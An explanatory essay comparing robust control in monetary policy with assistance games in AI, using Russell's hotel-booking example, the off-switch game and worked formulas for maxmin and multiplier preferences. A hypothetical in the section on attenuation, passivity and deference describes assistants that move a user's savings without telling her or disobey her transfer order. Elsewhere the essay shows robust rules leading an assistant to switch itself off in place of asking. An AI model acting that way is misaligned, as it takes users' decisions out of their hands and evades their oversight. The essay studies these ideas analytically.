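# Does robust control in macroeconomics predict how agents uncertain about their objective behave?

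## What are the two kinds of uncertainty, and what counts as conservative behaviour?

Robust control is one approach to choosing when the consequences are uncertain. Engineers developed it for systems they could not fully describe, and macroeconomists adopted it to ask how a central bank should set interest rates when it does not trust its own model of the economy. They choose a policy that performs acceptably under the worst model near the bank's original one. More recent work in artificial intelligence (AI) studies the assistance game, in which a machine maximises a person's utility without knowing what that utility is. Writers in both fields connect uncertainty with caution, but they may not mean the same kind of caution, and its cause may differ.

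Both fields use the same few terms. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for whoever is meant to benefit. A probability distribution assigns each possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. The expected utility of an act is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For example, a bet that gives a utility of 10 with probability 0.3 and zero otherwise has an expected utility of 3. The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Economists often minimise expected loss instead, which is equivalent because loss is utility with the sign reversed. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as "raise the interest rate by one point for every point of inflation above target".

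### Doubt about the model and doubt about the objective

Model uncertainty means not knowing which description of how the world responds to actions is correct. Barlevy (2009), in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, sets out the central bank's version of it. Let *y* be the gap between inflation and its target, *x* the gap that would open up if the bank did nothing, and *r* the change in the interest rate. Then

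*y* = *x* − *kr*,

where *k* measures how strongly the interest rate pushes inflation down. The bank observes *x* before it acts and wants *y* to be zero. If it knew *k*, it would set *r* = *x*/*k* and hit the target exactly. Suppose inflation is heading for two points above target. With *k* equal to 1, the right increase is two points. If *k* is really 0.5 the right increase is four points, and if *k* is 2 it is one. The bank has no doubt about what it wants, which is inflation on target. It doubts what its instrument does.

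That doubt can extend beyond one unknown number. *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2023) separates two worries. A decision maker may have a list of models and not know how much weight to give each. Or it may suspect that every model on the list is somewhat wrong, and want protection against unlisted models that are hard to distinguish from the listed ones using the data. For the central bank, the first worry is about the value of *k*, and the second is about whether the relation between interest rates and inflation is a straight line at all. A robust decision maker's benchmark model is the single model it starts from and fears may be wrong. Neither worry is about the bank's goals, because Hansen and Sargent's decision maker always knows how much it values each outcome.

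Objective uncertainty means not knowing which utility function one should maximise. The standard example comes from *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells it. Alice's AI assistant, Rob, must decide whether to book her into an expensive hotel. Rob may know the price, the size of the room and the walk to the station, but it does not know how much Alice would like to stay there given all that. In Russell's version, the value of the booking to Alice could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely.

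Russell thinks his field overlooked uncertainty about the objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he recalls that in the 1980s AI researchers stopped assuming certain knowledge of the world and of the effects of actions, but mostly went on treating the objective as known. He proposes machines built on three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. He writes that such machines will be more robust, more controllable and more deferential to people.

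The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Suppose Rob knows that Alice wants a quiet room but doesn't know whether the hotel is quiet. This is model uncertainty, but it could produce the same possible values, with the same probabilities, as uncertainty about Alice's tastes, and the expected utility of booking would then be the same. Russell acknowledges that if nothing can ever resolve uncertainty about the objective, an agent can average the competing objectives and act as if that average were certain. This no longer works if further evidence about the objective might arrive.

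So it matters where Rob can get the missing information. The natural source for Alice's tastes is Alice, while the source for the noise might be a website. But Alice may have stayed in the hotel before, and then she knows a fact about the world that Rob doesn't. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in a footnote to *The Off-Switch Game* that even a robot with perfect knowledge of a person's utility function could choose something that the person, who has better information, knows to be disastrous. A machine can therefore have reason to consult someone even when it has no doubt about the objective.

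### Ellsberg's urns

The doubts discussed so far have had probabilities attached, but often doubts do not. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, gave the classic demonstration that this matters to people. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he asks the reader to imagine two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One urn contains exactly 50 of each colour. The other contains an unknown mix, with anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls. A player who draws the colour he bet on wins $100.

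Most people who must bet on red prefer to draw from the urn with known contents, and most of them also choose that urn when they must bet on black. Let *q* be the probability that someone who makes both choices assigns to drawing red from the unknown urn. The first choice implies that *q* is below one half. The second implies that 1 − *q* is below one half, so *q* must also be above one half, which is impossible. Ordinary dislike of risk does not explain the pattern either, because a person who put *q* at one half would regard the two urns as equally risky.

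Ellsberg's second example uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. People commonly prefer a bet that pays $100 on red to one that pays $100 on black. They also commonly prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow", even though this second pair of bets only adds a $100 prize for yellow to both bets in the first pair. In the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, a change common to both options should never reverse a choice. A person whose choices obey Savage's rules behaves as if every uncertain event had a definite probability, but people who reverse their choice here do not.

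Ellsberg's evidence was statistically weak. He described hypothetical bets to colleagues, many of them eminent, and gave no counts. Some, including the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to Savage's rules, and a small minority preferred the unknown urn. The examples are persuasive because several people reviewed their answers, saw that they conflicted with the rules, and stood by them. Savage was one of these people, at least when Ellsberg last tried him. Experimenters later offered the choices to ordinary subjects, beginning with Becker and Brownson in 1964, and Barlevy reports that the results confirmed Ellsberg's conjecture.

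Ellsberg called the feature that troubles people ambiguity, and said it depends on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of their information. Economists now define ambiguity more exactly, as uncertainty for which the decision maker has a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. For the second urn, the set contains every distribution that gives red a probability of one third and divides the other two thirds between black and yellow.

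In Ellsberg's summary, people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, though they do not actually expect the worst. Simple pessimism about outcomes would not explain their choices, because every bet in these examples has the same worst result, winning nothing, and a person who looked only at that result would be indifferent between the bets. Economists later formalised Ellsberg's idea as maxmin expected utility, a rule that selects the act whose lowest expected utility over the set of distributions is highest.

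Ambiguity is a separate matter from the distinction between models and objectives. A decision maker can have one distribution or many, and can have them about either thing:

| What is in doubt | One probability distribution | Only a set of distributions |
|---|---|---|
| How the world responds | A central bank that knows the odds of each value of *k* | A central bank that knows only the range in which *k* lies |
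| What the person wants | Rob, with a definite probability for each value of the booking to Alice | An assistant that cannot settle on one probability that Alice wants the hotel |

Robust control belongs in the upper right of this table and the usual assistance game in the lower left, so they differ in two respects. If an assistant in Rob's position behaves unlike a robust central bank, the reason might be that the assistant is uncertain about an objective, or only that it has definite probabilities and the bank does not.

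### Attenuation, passivity and deference

"Conservative" and "cautious" cover at least three sorts of behaviour in this literature, and arguments slide easily from one to another.

Attenuation is responding less strongly to news than one would if the model were known for certain. Central bankers call it gradualism, a word that, according to Barlevy, many people now treat as a synonym for caution. Its best-known source is a 1967 model by the economist William Brainard, in which the bank does not know *k* but does know its average and its variance, a measure of how widely it may stray from that average. Suppose the average is 1, the variance is 0.25, and inflation is again heading for two points above target. The bank's loss is the square of the gap that remains. If it raises the interest rate by the full two points, it closes the gap on average, but it magnifies any error about *k*, and its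 expected loss is 2² × 0.25 = 1. If it raises the rate by only 1.6 points, it leaves an average gap of 0.4, but its expected loss falls to 0.4² + 1.6² × 0.25 = 0.8, the lowest it can achieve. The bank still acts forcefully, but its response is a fifth smaller than it would be if it knew that *k* was 1.

Passivity means taking no action, or keeping the status quo. A central bank that leaves the interest rate alone whatever happens to inflation is passive, and so is an assistant that never books anything.

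Deference is leaving the choice to a human and abiding by it, even if the human chooses to switch the agent off. Neth points out that an assistant might listen to Alice's answer and then do what it thought best anyway, in which case it has gathered information without deferring. Deference also differs from passivity. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot may act directly, switch itself off, or propose the act and let a human decide. A robot that switches itself off does nothing dangerous, but it is being passive rather than deferring, because the human has no say.

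An example in which an assistant can choose how much money to move shows how different attenuation, passivity and deference can be. Alice has $10,000 in a savings account, and her assistant thinks an investment fund would probably serve her better. One assistant, worried that its forecast is wrong, moves $6,000 without telling anyone, which is attenuation without deference. A second leaves all the money where it is, also without telling Alice, and is only passive. A third proposes moving the whole $10,000, waits for Alice's approval, and then moves it all. It defers completely, yet takes the boldest action of the three. Passivity can even conflict with deference, as it would if Alice ordered the transfer and the second assistant disobeyed her by still leaving the money alone.

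The standard examples in the two fields hide these differences because neither allows all three. Brainard's bank can adjust its policy by degrees, so it can attenuate, but the model has nobody it could hand the decision to. Rob can hand the decision to Alice but can't attenuate, because a hotel booking is all or nothing. A fair comparison of the theories requires putting a robust decision maker in Rob's position and giving it the same options.

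### The hotel, with two outcomes

A simpler version of Russell's example makes that possible. Booking the hotel is worth +60 to Alice if she wants it and −40 if she does not. Being switched off, which here means that no booking takes place, is worth 0. The benchmark probability that she wants the hotel is 0.6. The expected utility of booking is then

0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × (−40) = 36 − 16 = 20.

In Russell's original, the expected utility of booking is 10. The chance that Alice would welcome the booking is also 60% there, but the values are spread evenly between the two extremes, so the average gain is 30 instead of 60 and the average loss is 20 instead of 40. Using only two outcomes lets a single number, the probability *p* that Alice wants the hotel, describe all of the assistant's uncertainty. Booking then has an expected utility of 100*p* − 40, which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.4. An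 assistant that trusts the figure of 0.6, and can only book or switch itself off, will book.

Suppose the assistant also has the third option from the off-switch game, which is to propose the booking and abide by Alice's answer. Suppose too that it distrusts the 0.6 as a robust central bank distrusts its benchmark value of *k*, and chooses by the rules economists have worked out for such a bank. Does it leave the decision to Alice? More generally, does a theory of caution about models predict deference about objectives?

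Careful behaviour counts as a yes only if the assistant prefers the third option, asking, to both of the others, and does so because it distrusts the 0.6. An otherwise identical assistant with full confidence in that number would then have less reason to ask. Booking nothing in response to doubt does not count, because under the assistant's own benchmark there is a 0.6 probability that Alice wanted the hotel room, and she would lose it without being told.

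## How does a robust decision maker choose?

If the assistant had a better figure than 0.6, it could keep maximising expected utility. A robust decision maker has no such figure and can only specify which alternatives it takes seriously, or how far from its benchmark they can be, so it needs a rule that requires only that information.

### The worst case over a set of distributions

The basic rule comes from Abraham Wald, a statistician who in the 1940s recast statistics as a problem of choosing under uncertainty. Wald's decision maker believes that one model on a list is true but has no probabilities for the models. It works out the expected loss of each decision under every model, then chooses the decision whose largest expected loss is smallest, so statisticians call the rule minimax. The same rule is called maxmin when it is stated in terms of utility instead of loss.

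Suppose the assistant takes seriously every probability from 0.3 to 0.8 that Alice wants the hotel. The expected utility of booking could then be anything from −10 to 40. Being switched off is worth 0 whatever the probability, so the assistant compares the worst case of booking, −10, with 0 and switches itself off. The benchmark of 0.6 doesn't affect this choice, and neither would raising the top of the range from 0.8 to 1. The assistant switches itself off whenever the range extends below 0.4, the probability at which booking breaks even.

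In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived such a rule from conditions on a person's choices, as Savage had done for expected utility. Anyone who meets their conditions behaves as if they had a utility function *u* and a set *C* of probability distributions, and valued each act at

min over *q* in *C* of E*q*[*u*],

where E*q*[*u*] is the act's expected utility under the distribution *q*. This is maxmin expected utility. The person's choices also reveal exactly which distributions are in *C*. Wald's list was meant to reflect what a scientist knows, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's set is purely subjective, and Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, point out that nothing in the 1989 theory connects it to evidence.

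Two of Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions, or axioms, replace the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under independence, mixing two acts with the same third act, at the same known odds, never changes which of the two a person prefers.

Uncertainty aversion means that a person who is indifferent between two acts finds a mixture of them at known odds at least as good as either. In Ellsberg's example, an urn holds an unknown mix of red and black balls, and we can let a winning bet be worth 100. If any mix is possible, a bet on either colour has a worst-case expected value of 0. A player can hedge by tossing a fair coin to choose the colour. She then wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so her worst-case expected value is 50.

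Certainty independence keeps the independence axiom only where the third act has the same value in every state of the world. Mixing in such an act should not change a preference, because it cannot hedge anything. An uncertain third act can provide a hedge and so change a preference. Suppose a player who is indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on black mixes each half and half with a bet on black. The bet on red becomes the coin toss, worth 50, while the bet on black is unchanged and still worth 0, so the player now prefers the first mixture.

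The rule also reproduces the common choices for Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A bet on red is worth 33 and a bet on black is worth 0, while a bet on "black or yellow" is worth 67 and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth 33.

### Staying close to a benchmark

Maxmin expected utility does not specify where its set of models comes from, as Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2002) note in *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion*. In robust control, the set contains the models that are statistically close to a benchmark. This suits someone who has spent years on the benchmark model and still thinks it roughly right. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, trace the idea to control engineers, who found that policies designed for a supposedly correct model sometimes performed much worse than they should have. From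 the mid-1970s, the engineers developed ways to design policies for every model in a neighbourhood of the benchmark.

Closeness here means low relative entropy. Write *p* for the benchmark distribution and *q* for an alternative. The relative entropy of *q* with respect to *p* is

*R*(*q*‖*p*) = sum over outcomes *s* of *q*(*s*) log[*q*(*s*)/*p*(*s*)],

with natural logarithms. It measures how much evidence against *p* an average observation would provide if *q* were true. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they separate. For the hotel, an alternative probability of 0.5 has a relative entropy of 0.02 with respect to the benchmark of 0.6, and an alternative of 0.3 has 0.18, so three times the distance brings nine times the entropy. Relative entropy is infinite if *q* gives some chance to an outcome that *p* rules out. A robust decision maker can therefore fear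 that its benchmark has the odds wrong, but never guards against an outcome to which the benchmark gives no chance at all.

Economists use relative entropy in two ways. In the constraint form, the decision maker considers every *q* whose relative entropy is at most some limit *η*, and chooses the policy whose worst case over that set is best. This is maxmin expected utility applied to that set. If *η* is 0.184, the lowest probability the assistant considers is 0.3, booking is again worth −10, and the assistant switches itself off.

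The multiplier form has no limit. The decision maker considers every *q* but adds a penalty for distance, and values each act at

min over *q* of {E*q*[*u*] + *θ* *R*(*q*‖*p*)} = −*θ* log E*p*[exp(−*u*/*θ*)].

The number *θ* measures the decision maker's confidence in the benchmark. If it is infinite, the penalty rules out any departure from the benchmark, and the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. A low *θ* puts only a small penalty on considering extreme models.

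Hansen and Sargent derive the right-hand side in a draft textbook. At the minimum, a small shift of probability from one outcome to another must leave the total unchanged, so *u* + *θ* log(*q*/*p*) must be the same for every outcome. That makes *q* proportional to *p* exp(−*u*/*θ*). The worst model therefore multiplies each benchmark probability by a factor that is larger for worse outcomes, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Substituting this *q* into the left-hand side gives the logarithm on the right.

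With *θ* = 50, the factor for a booking that Alice wants is exp(−60/50), or about 0.301, and the factor for one she does not want is exp(40/50), or about 2.226. Their average under the benchmark is

0.6 × 0.301 + 0.4 × 2.226 = 1.071,

and the value of booking is −50 × log 1.071, or about −3.4. The distorted probability that Alice wants the hotel is 0.181/1.071, or about 0.17. Under that probability booking has an expected utility of about −23, and the penalty gives back nearly 20. So this assistant too would rather be off than book, though by a smaller margin than the one that considers every probability from 0.3 to 0.8.

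Economists often describe the minimum as an opponent's move. The decision maker picks a policy, and a malevolent "nature" picks the model under which that policy does worst, in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. If the decision maker is a central bank, nature can add a small push to each shock that hits the economy. The push can depend on past events, so shocks that the bank's model treats as unrelated can come in long runs. The decision maker does not believe that the world is hostile, and Hansen and Sargent stress that the opponent is a fictitious device for computing a policy.

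The multiplier value gives the decision maker a guarantee. Because it is a minimum, the expected utility of an act under any *q* is at least that value minus *θR*(*q*‖*p*). The assistant with *θ* = 50 therefore knows that booking yields at least −3.4 − 50*R* on average, whatever the true model is. Hansen and Sargent compare a central bank's ordinary optimal policy with two robust ones, using a small model of inflation and unemployment by the economist Laurence Ball. The ordinary policy does best if Ball's model is exactly right, but the robust policies do better once the model that generates the data is far enough from Ball's in the harmful direction.

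The multiplier form's *θ* can serve as the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint form's limit *η*. Hansen and colleagues prove that every constraint problem has a multiplier problem with the same solution, although the two forms rank the rejected policies differently. In the hotel example, however, the choice of form can change what the assistant does. At *θ* = 80, the multiplier opponent lowers the probability to 0.3, as the constraint opponent does, but the penalty raises the value of booking to about +4.7, so the multiplier assistant books when the constraint assistant would not. The multiplier assistant would refuse only if *θ* were just below 60 or lower. Going from a multiplier problem to a matching constraint problem requires the result to be the same whichever side moves first, and an all-or-nothing booking violates that condition.

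### How much distrust is reasonable?

The choice now depends on how much the decision maker distrusts the benchmark model, which *θ* or *η* sets, and a sufficiently distrustful one will refuse almost anything. Hansen and Sargent therefore tie the amount of distrust to data. Suppose a statistician knows that a sample of a given length came from either the benchmark or the worst-case model, starts with even odds, and picks the model that makes the sample more likely. The detection error probability is the chance of picking the wrong one. It is 0.5 when the two models are identical and falls as they grow more different. If the probability is high, past data could not have ruled out the worst-case model, and fearing that model is reasonable.

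With 147 observations from Ball's model and a penalty of *θ* = 25, the detection error probability is 0.25. Hansen and Sargent conclude that a central bank could sensibly want protection against models that far from its own. Detection error probabilities can be compared across settings, unlike values of *θ*, which are measured in units of utility.

To apply this test to Alice, suppose the assistant's only evidence is five earlier trips, on each of which she either wanted such a hotel or did not. A statistician using that evidence to tell a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.3 would be wrong 24% of the time, close to Hansen and Sargent's figure for Ball's model. The distorted probability of 0.17 that goes with *θ* = 50 is easier to detect, with an error of 14%. By the standard of a 25% error, *θ* should be about 80, and a multiplier assistant would book. A constraint assistant that feared everything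 down to 0.3 would still refuse. In the hotel example, then, a robust assistant prefers to be off only at certain levels of distrust, and the evidence is not enough to settle which level is right.

After fifty trips, the error in telling 0.6 from 0.3 would be only 1.4%, and the assistant could stop worrying about that alternative. Robust control still allows doubt to last, for two reasons that Hansen and colleagues give. First, at each date their opponent may distort only events that have not yet happened, and the data already in hand do not reduce how much it may distort them. Second, they require only that the feared models be hard to distinguish from the benchmark over any finite stretch of time. Two such models can make different predictions about the distant future, so people who start from them need never come to agree. Even after learning a good deal about Alice's habits from fifty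 trips, the assistant could still doubt that her next trip will be like the others.

Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, considers a fixed level of distrust a weakness. A good decision rule should guarantee a safe payoff even when all the agent's models are wrong, and should leave no regret in the long run when one of them is right. Neither expected utility nor the original robust control does both. Lanzani's agent adjusts its distrust according to how well its models have explained past data. If one model is correct, the agent ends up maximising expected utility. If all are wrong, its long-run behaviour depends on how it judges their poor fit. A lenient agent attributes the poor fit to chance and also ends up maximising expected utility, while an overly demanding agent ends up using maxmin. If an agent judges the fit as a good statistician would and its behaviour settles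 down, it ends up using robust control, with a level of distrust that reflects how badly its best model fits.

### Doubt about the odds and doubt about the models

Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini brought these rules into one family in 2006. Under their variational preferences, a decision maker values an act at the minimum over *q* of E*q*[*u*] + *c*(*q*), where *c*(*q*) is a penalty on the distribution *q*. A penalty of zero inside a set and infinity outside it gives maxmin expected utility, and a penalty of *θR*(*q*‖*p*) gives the multiplier form. The family is wider because it rests on a weaker form of certainty independence. When two acts are mixed with the same sure act, replacing that sure act with another still cannot reverse the preference between the mixtures, but changing the mixing weights can.

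Suppose, in the hotel example, that a random device gives the booking a one-in-ten chance of going ahead, and otherwise nothing happens. Averaged over the device, the two possible results are now worth +6 and −4. The maxmin assistant values this offer at −1 and declines it, as it did the full booking. The multiplier assistant with *θ* = 50 also declined the full booking, but it values this offer at about +1.8 and accepts. The stakes are a tenth of what they were while the penalty for distorting the odds is unchanged, so its opponent can do much less harm. A multiplier assistant is therefore much more cautious about large gambles than about small ones.

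Tomasz Strzalecki later showed, as Hansen and Sargent report, that the multiplier form is the only one left in this family if Savage's sure-thing principle is added to the other axioms. But people violate that principle in Ellsberg's example with three colours, so a decision maker that applies the multiplier formula directly to the colour of the ball can't make the choices that motivated the subject. It ranks acts exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would if it trusted the benchmark and had the utility function −exp(−*u*/*θ*), which expresses extra dislike of risk. So someone who watched the assistant refuse the hotel could not tell whether it distrusted the 0.6 or accepted it and disliked gambling with Alice's comfort.

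Ellsberg's choices become possible again if the decision maker doubts the composition of the urn instead of the draw. In the smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, the decision maker assigns a probability to each possible composition. The decision maker calculates an act's expected utility under each composition and averages a concave function of the results, so an act loses value when its expected utility varies with the composition. A bet on black loses value this way, but a bet on red does not, because its expected utility is the same whatever the mix of black and yellow. If the concave function is exponential, the formula is again the multiplier one, applied to the probabilities of the compositions.

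It matters here whether the decision maker doubts the weights on the models or the models themselves, the two worries Hansen and Sargent distinguish. They read the axioms of Maccheroni and co-authors and of Strzalecki as expressing doubt about the weights, although worry about wrong models had motivated those axioms. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) splits relative entropy into a part from the weights and a part from the models themselves. When Hansen and Miao let the decision maker act at ever shorter intervals with a fixed penalty, caution about the models remained but caution about the weights disappeared. They could preserve caution about the weights only by shrinking the penalty in proportion to the interval.

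Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues combine both worries in one rule. Their decision maker has a set *Q* of structured models, which it can defend on scientific grounds, and surrounds them with unstructured models that serve only as a "protective belt". In the version with relative entropy, the value of an act is the lowest multiplier value it gets when each structured model in *Q* is used in turn as the benchmark. Suppose the assistant can defend any probability from 0.5 to 0.7. If it trusts that range, the worst case is 0.5 and booking is worth +10. If its only model is 0.6 and it distrusts that model with *θ* = 100, booking is worth +7.7. It books in either case. But if it has the whole range and distrusts every model in it with *θ* = 100, booking is worth −2.0, so it switches itself off. In this framework, maxmin expected utility describes someone who dislikes not knowing which model is right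 but does not fear that all of them are wrong.

In the axioms behind this rule, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues distinguish the comparisons that a decision maker can justify, which may be incomplete, from the choices it has to make anyway. Consistency requires its choices to follow a justified comparison wherever there is one. Caution requires it to take a sure act whenever it cannot justify taking an uncertain one instead. For the assistant, the sure act is to be switched off, so its preference for being off comes partly from an assumption about what to do when it cannot justify either choice. Other assumptions are possible. Lanzani's agent averages the multiplier values of its models instead of taking the lowest. With equal weights on the probabilities from 0.5 to 0.7 and *θ* = 100, an assistant that averages values the booking at about +7.9 and goes ahead.

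Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, applies the version without caution to games in which each player is unsure how the others will behave and no player sees everything the others do. Earlier work found that when ambiguity-averse players at least observe their own payoffs, more aversion can only add to the patterns of play that can persist. Formenti finds that this does not hold in general once players also fear that all their conjectures are wrong.

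### The utility function stays fixed

Each of these rules takes a minimum or an average over probabilities, and none varies *u*. Hansen and Miao explicitly assume that utility does not depend on the unknown parameter. The main theorem of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues uses the same utility function whichever set of models the decision maker has. The opponent can make a welcome booking unlikely but cannot change its utility.

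The assistant retreats to being switched off because that is a sure act, and it is sure only because its utility is known to be 0 under every model. If the assistant were also unsure how much Alice minded having no room, switching itself off would also be a gamble, and a cautious assistant would have no special reason to choose it.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues remark that unknown parameters could enter the utility function with modest reframing, and the hotel example already uses this kind of reframing. It treats Alice's taste as a fact about the world, like the street noise, and measures every result on one fixed scale of how good it is for her. The assistant then knows how good a wanted room and an unwanted one would be for Alice, and is unsure only which of the two it would be booking.

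## Does fear of a wrong model make policy cautious?

The robust assistant in the hotel example can only book or let itself be switched off, which is certain to be worth 0. A central bank can move its interest rate by any amount, and it also incurs a loss if it leaves inflation alone. The first studies of robust policies for central banks, around 1999, mostly found that a bank that distrusts its model should respond to news more strongly than one that trusts it. Some readers thought this was true of robust policies in general. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, quotes Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, as saying in 2007 that concern about worst cases may amplify a policy response instead of weakening it. Barlevy argues that robustness does not inherently make policy responses stronger or weaker, and that the early results came from the particular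 models economists had used.

### Doubt about the strength of the instrument

Brainard's attenuation result rests on a slightly fuller version of the central bank's equation. With *y* again the gap between inflation and its target, *x* the gap if the bank did nothing, and *r* the rise in the interest rate, it is

*y* = *x* − (*k* + *t*)*r* + *u*.

Here *k* is the average effect of the interest rate, and *t* is the unknown amount by which the true effect differs from that average. The last term, *u*, is a disturbance that arrives after the bank has acted. Both *t* and *u* average zero, with variances *s*² and *v*², and they are independent of each other. The bank's expected loss, the average of *y*², is then

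(*x* − *kr*)² + *s*²*r*² + *v*².

At the minimum, a small change in *r* makes no difference, so −2*k*(*x* − *kr*) + 2*s*²*r* = 0, and

*r* = *kx*/(*k*² + *s*²).

With *k* = 1, *s*² = 0.25 and *x* = 2, this gives the 1.6 points of the earlier example, compared with two points for a bank that knows *k*. The bank that is uncertain about *k* responds less because the term *s*²*r*² grows with its response. The variance of *u* does not affect *r*, so a bank that expects large unforeseeable shocks will miss its target by more, but should respond to the news it has as if those shocks did not exist.

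Brainard's result therefore concerns doubt about what the instrument does. Giannoni (2002) notes in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?* that it also requires *t* and *u* not to be too strongly correlated. If their covariance is *c*, the best response becomes (*kx* + *c*)/(*k*² + *s*²), which in this example exceeds two points when *c* is above 0.5. The instrument then tends to be strong when extra inflation arrives, so a large response offsets part of the shock.

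Barlevy gives the same bank less information. It knows that *t* lies between *a* and *b*, with *a* below zero and *b* above it, but it has no probabilities for the values in between. It therefore uses Wald's minimax rule. For any response, the largest loss occurs at one end of the range. If the instrument is as weak as possible, inflation stays above target by *x* − (*k* + *a*)*r*. If it is as strong as possible, the bank overshoots by (*k* + *b*)*r* − *x*. Whenever one of these misses is larger than the other, the bank can reduce it by adjusting *r*, so the best response makes them equal:

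*r* = *x*/(*k* + (*a* + *b*)/2).

This formula assumes that *k* + *a* is positive, so the bank is at least sure that raising the rate lowers inflation. If *k* + *a* is negative, either raising or cutting the rate might push inflation up. Any move could then leave a gap larger than *x*, so the robust bank does nothing.

The table shows the results for *k* = 1 and *x* = 2. Its last column uses Brainard's formula for a bank that considers every value in the range equally likely.

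| Range of *t* | Fall in inflation per point of interest | Robust response | Largest gap it could leave | Response with equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.43 |
| −0.8 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 1.2 | 2.86 | 1.43 | 2.44 |
| −1.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 1.2 | 0 | 2 | 2.42 |

A bank that trusted *k* = 1 would raise the rate by two points in every row. In the first row, the instrument might be much stronger than expected, so the main danger is overshooting and the robust bank raises the rate by less, as Brainard's does. In the second row, the main danger is that the instrument barely works, so the robust bank raises the rate by more. The last column supports Barlevy's claim that a lopsided range produces these results, since a bank that averages over the range departs from two points in the same direction as the robust bank in both rows.

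In the third row, the averaging bank raises the rate by 2.42 points because the instrument probably works, while the robust bank leaves the rate unchanged. Here passivity does come from the worst-case rule, and it sets in abruptly. With *b* at 0.2, moving *a* from −0.99 to −1.01 takes the robust response from 3.3 points to zero. The large response was hardly worth making, because it only lowered the largest possible gap from 2 to 1.97, and if the true effect is 1 it overshoots the target by 1.3 points. Barlevy says this feature of robust control has a "tail-wagging-the-dog aspect" that some may find unappealing. He also discusses a 2009 paper by the economists Narayana Kocherlakota and Christopher Phelan, which contains another case where doing nothing is the minimax policy. In that case, intervention cannot improve on the good outcome but makes a second, worse outcome possible.

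If the range is symmetric around zero, the robust bank responds exactly as if it trusted *k*. Barlevy expects symmetric ranges to be common when a bank builds its range from past data, unless errors in one direction are harder to detect than errors in the other. So in Brainard's setting, distrust of the model can weaken the response, strengthen it, eliminate it or leave it unchanged.

### Why the early robust rules were aggressive

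The early studies used models in which inflation and output change over time, and most of them described policy by a Taylor rule. This rule sets the interest rate as a weighted sum of inflation and the output gap, which is the difference between actual output and the level the economy can sustain. John Taylor, who proposed the rule in 1993, put a weight of 1.5 on inflation and 0.5 on the output gap.

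Thomas Sargent's 1999 comment on Ball was one of the first of these studies. Sargent took Ball's model of a small open economy, which treats shocks as unrelated from one period to the next, and supposed that the bank feared they might be correlated over time. A parameter *σ* measures the bank's distrust of the model, much as the penalty *θ* does in the multiplier formula. It is zero if the bank trusts the model and becomes more negative as distrust grows. Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty*, used a two-equation model that Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson had estimated from postwar US data. They compared several descriptions of its possible errors, from arbitrary errors in everything to small fixed errors in two coefficients. Giannoni used a model in which households and firms look ahead, and assumed the bank knew only a range for each of two slopes,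 one governing how strongly spending reacts to the interest rate and the other how strongly prices react to output.

| Study | What the bank doubts | Weights if it trusts the model | Robust weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent on Ball, *σ* = −0.2 | Whether shocks are unrelated over time | 0.82 on an index of monetary conditions, 1.04 on output | 2.08 and 1.55 |
| Onatski and Stock | Shocks and model together, almost without restriction | 2.71 on inflation, 1.58 on output | 6.42 and 2.75 |
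| Onatski and Stock | All the model's coefficients, which may change over time | 2.71 and 1.58 | 3.2 and 2.3 |
| Giannoni | Two slopes, each within a 95% confidence interval | 2.22 on inflation, with output fixed at 0.5 | 8.29, with output fixed at 0.5 |

Sargent explains that the bank guards against shocks that are larger and longer-lasting than its model implies. It therefore treats a one-off rise in inflation as the possible start of a series of rises and tightens policy more. In his calculations, this raises a measure of volatility under the benchmark model from 1.57 to 1.97 but lowers the bank's exposure to the most damaging pattern of shocks from 3.13 to 2.22. He concludes that robust caution need not mean doing less, because what counts as cautious depends on the model the bank starts from.

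Barlevy isolates the role of persistence in a simpler model. Suppose the bank knows that *k* = 1 but must set the rate before it sees this period's gap *x*. It knows only that *x* equals *ρ* times last period's gap plus a new shock of variance *V*, and it responds to last period's gap with a fixed weight *g*. If *ρ* were known, the best weight would be *g* = *ρ*. Otherwise the bank's average loss is

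*V*[1 + (*ρ* − *g*)²/(1 − *ρ*²)].

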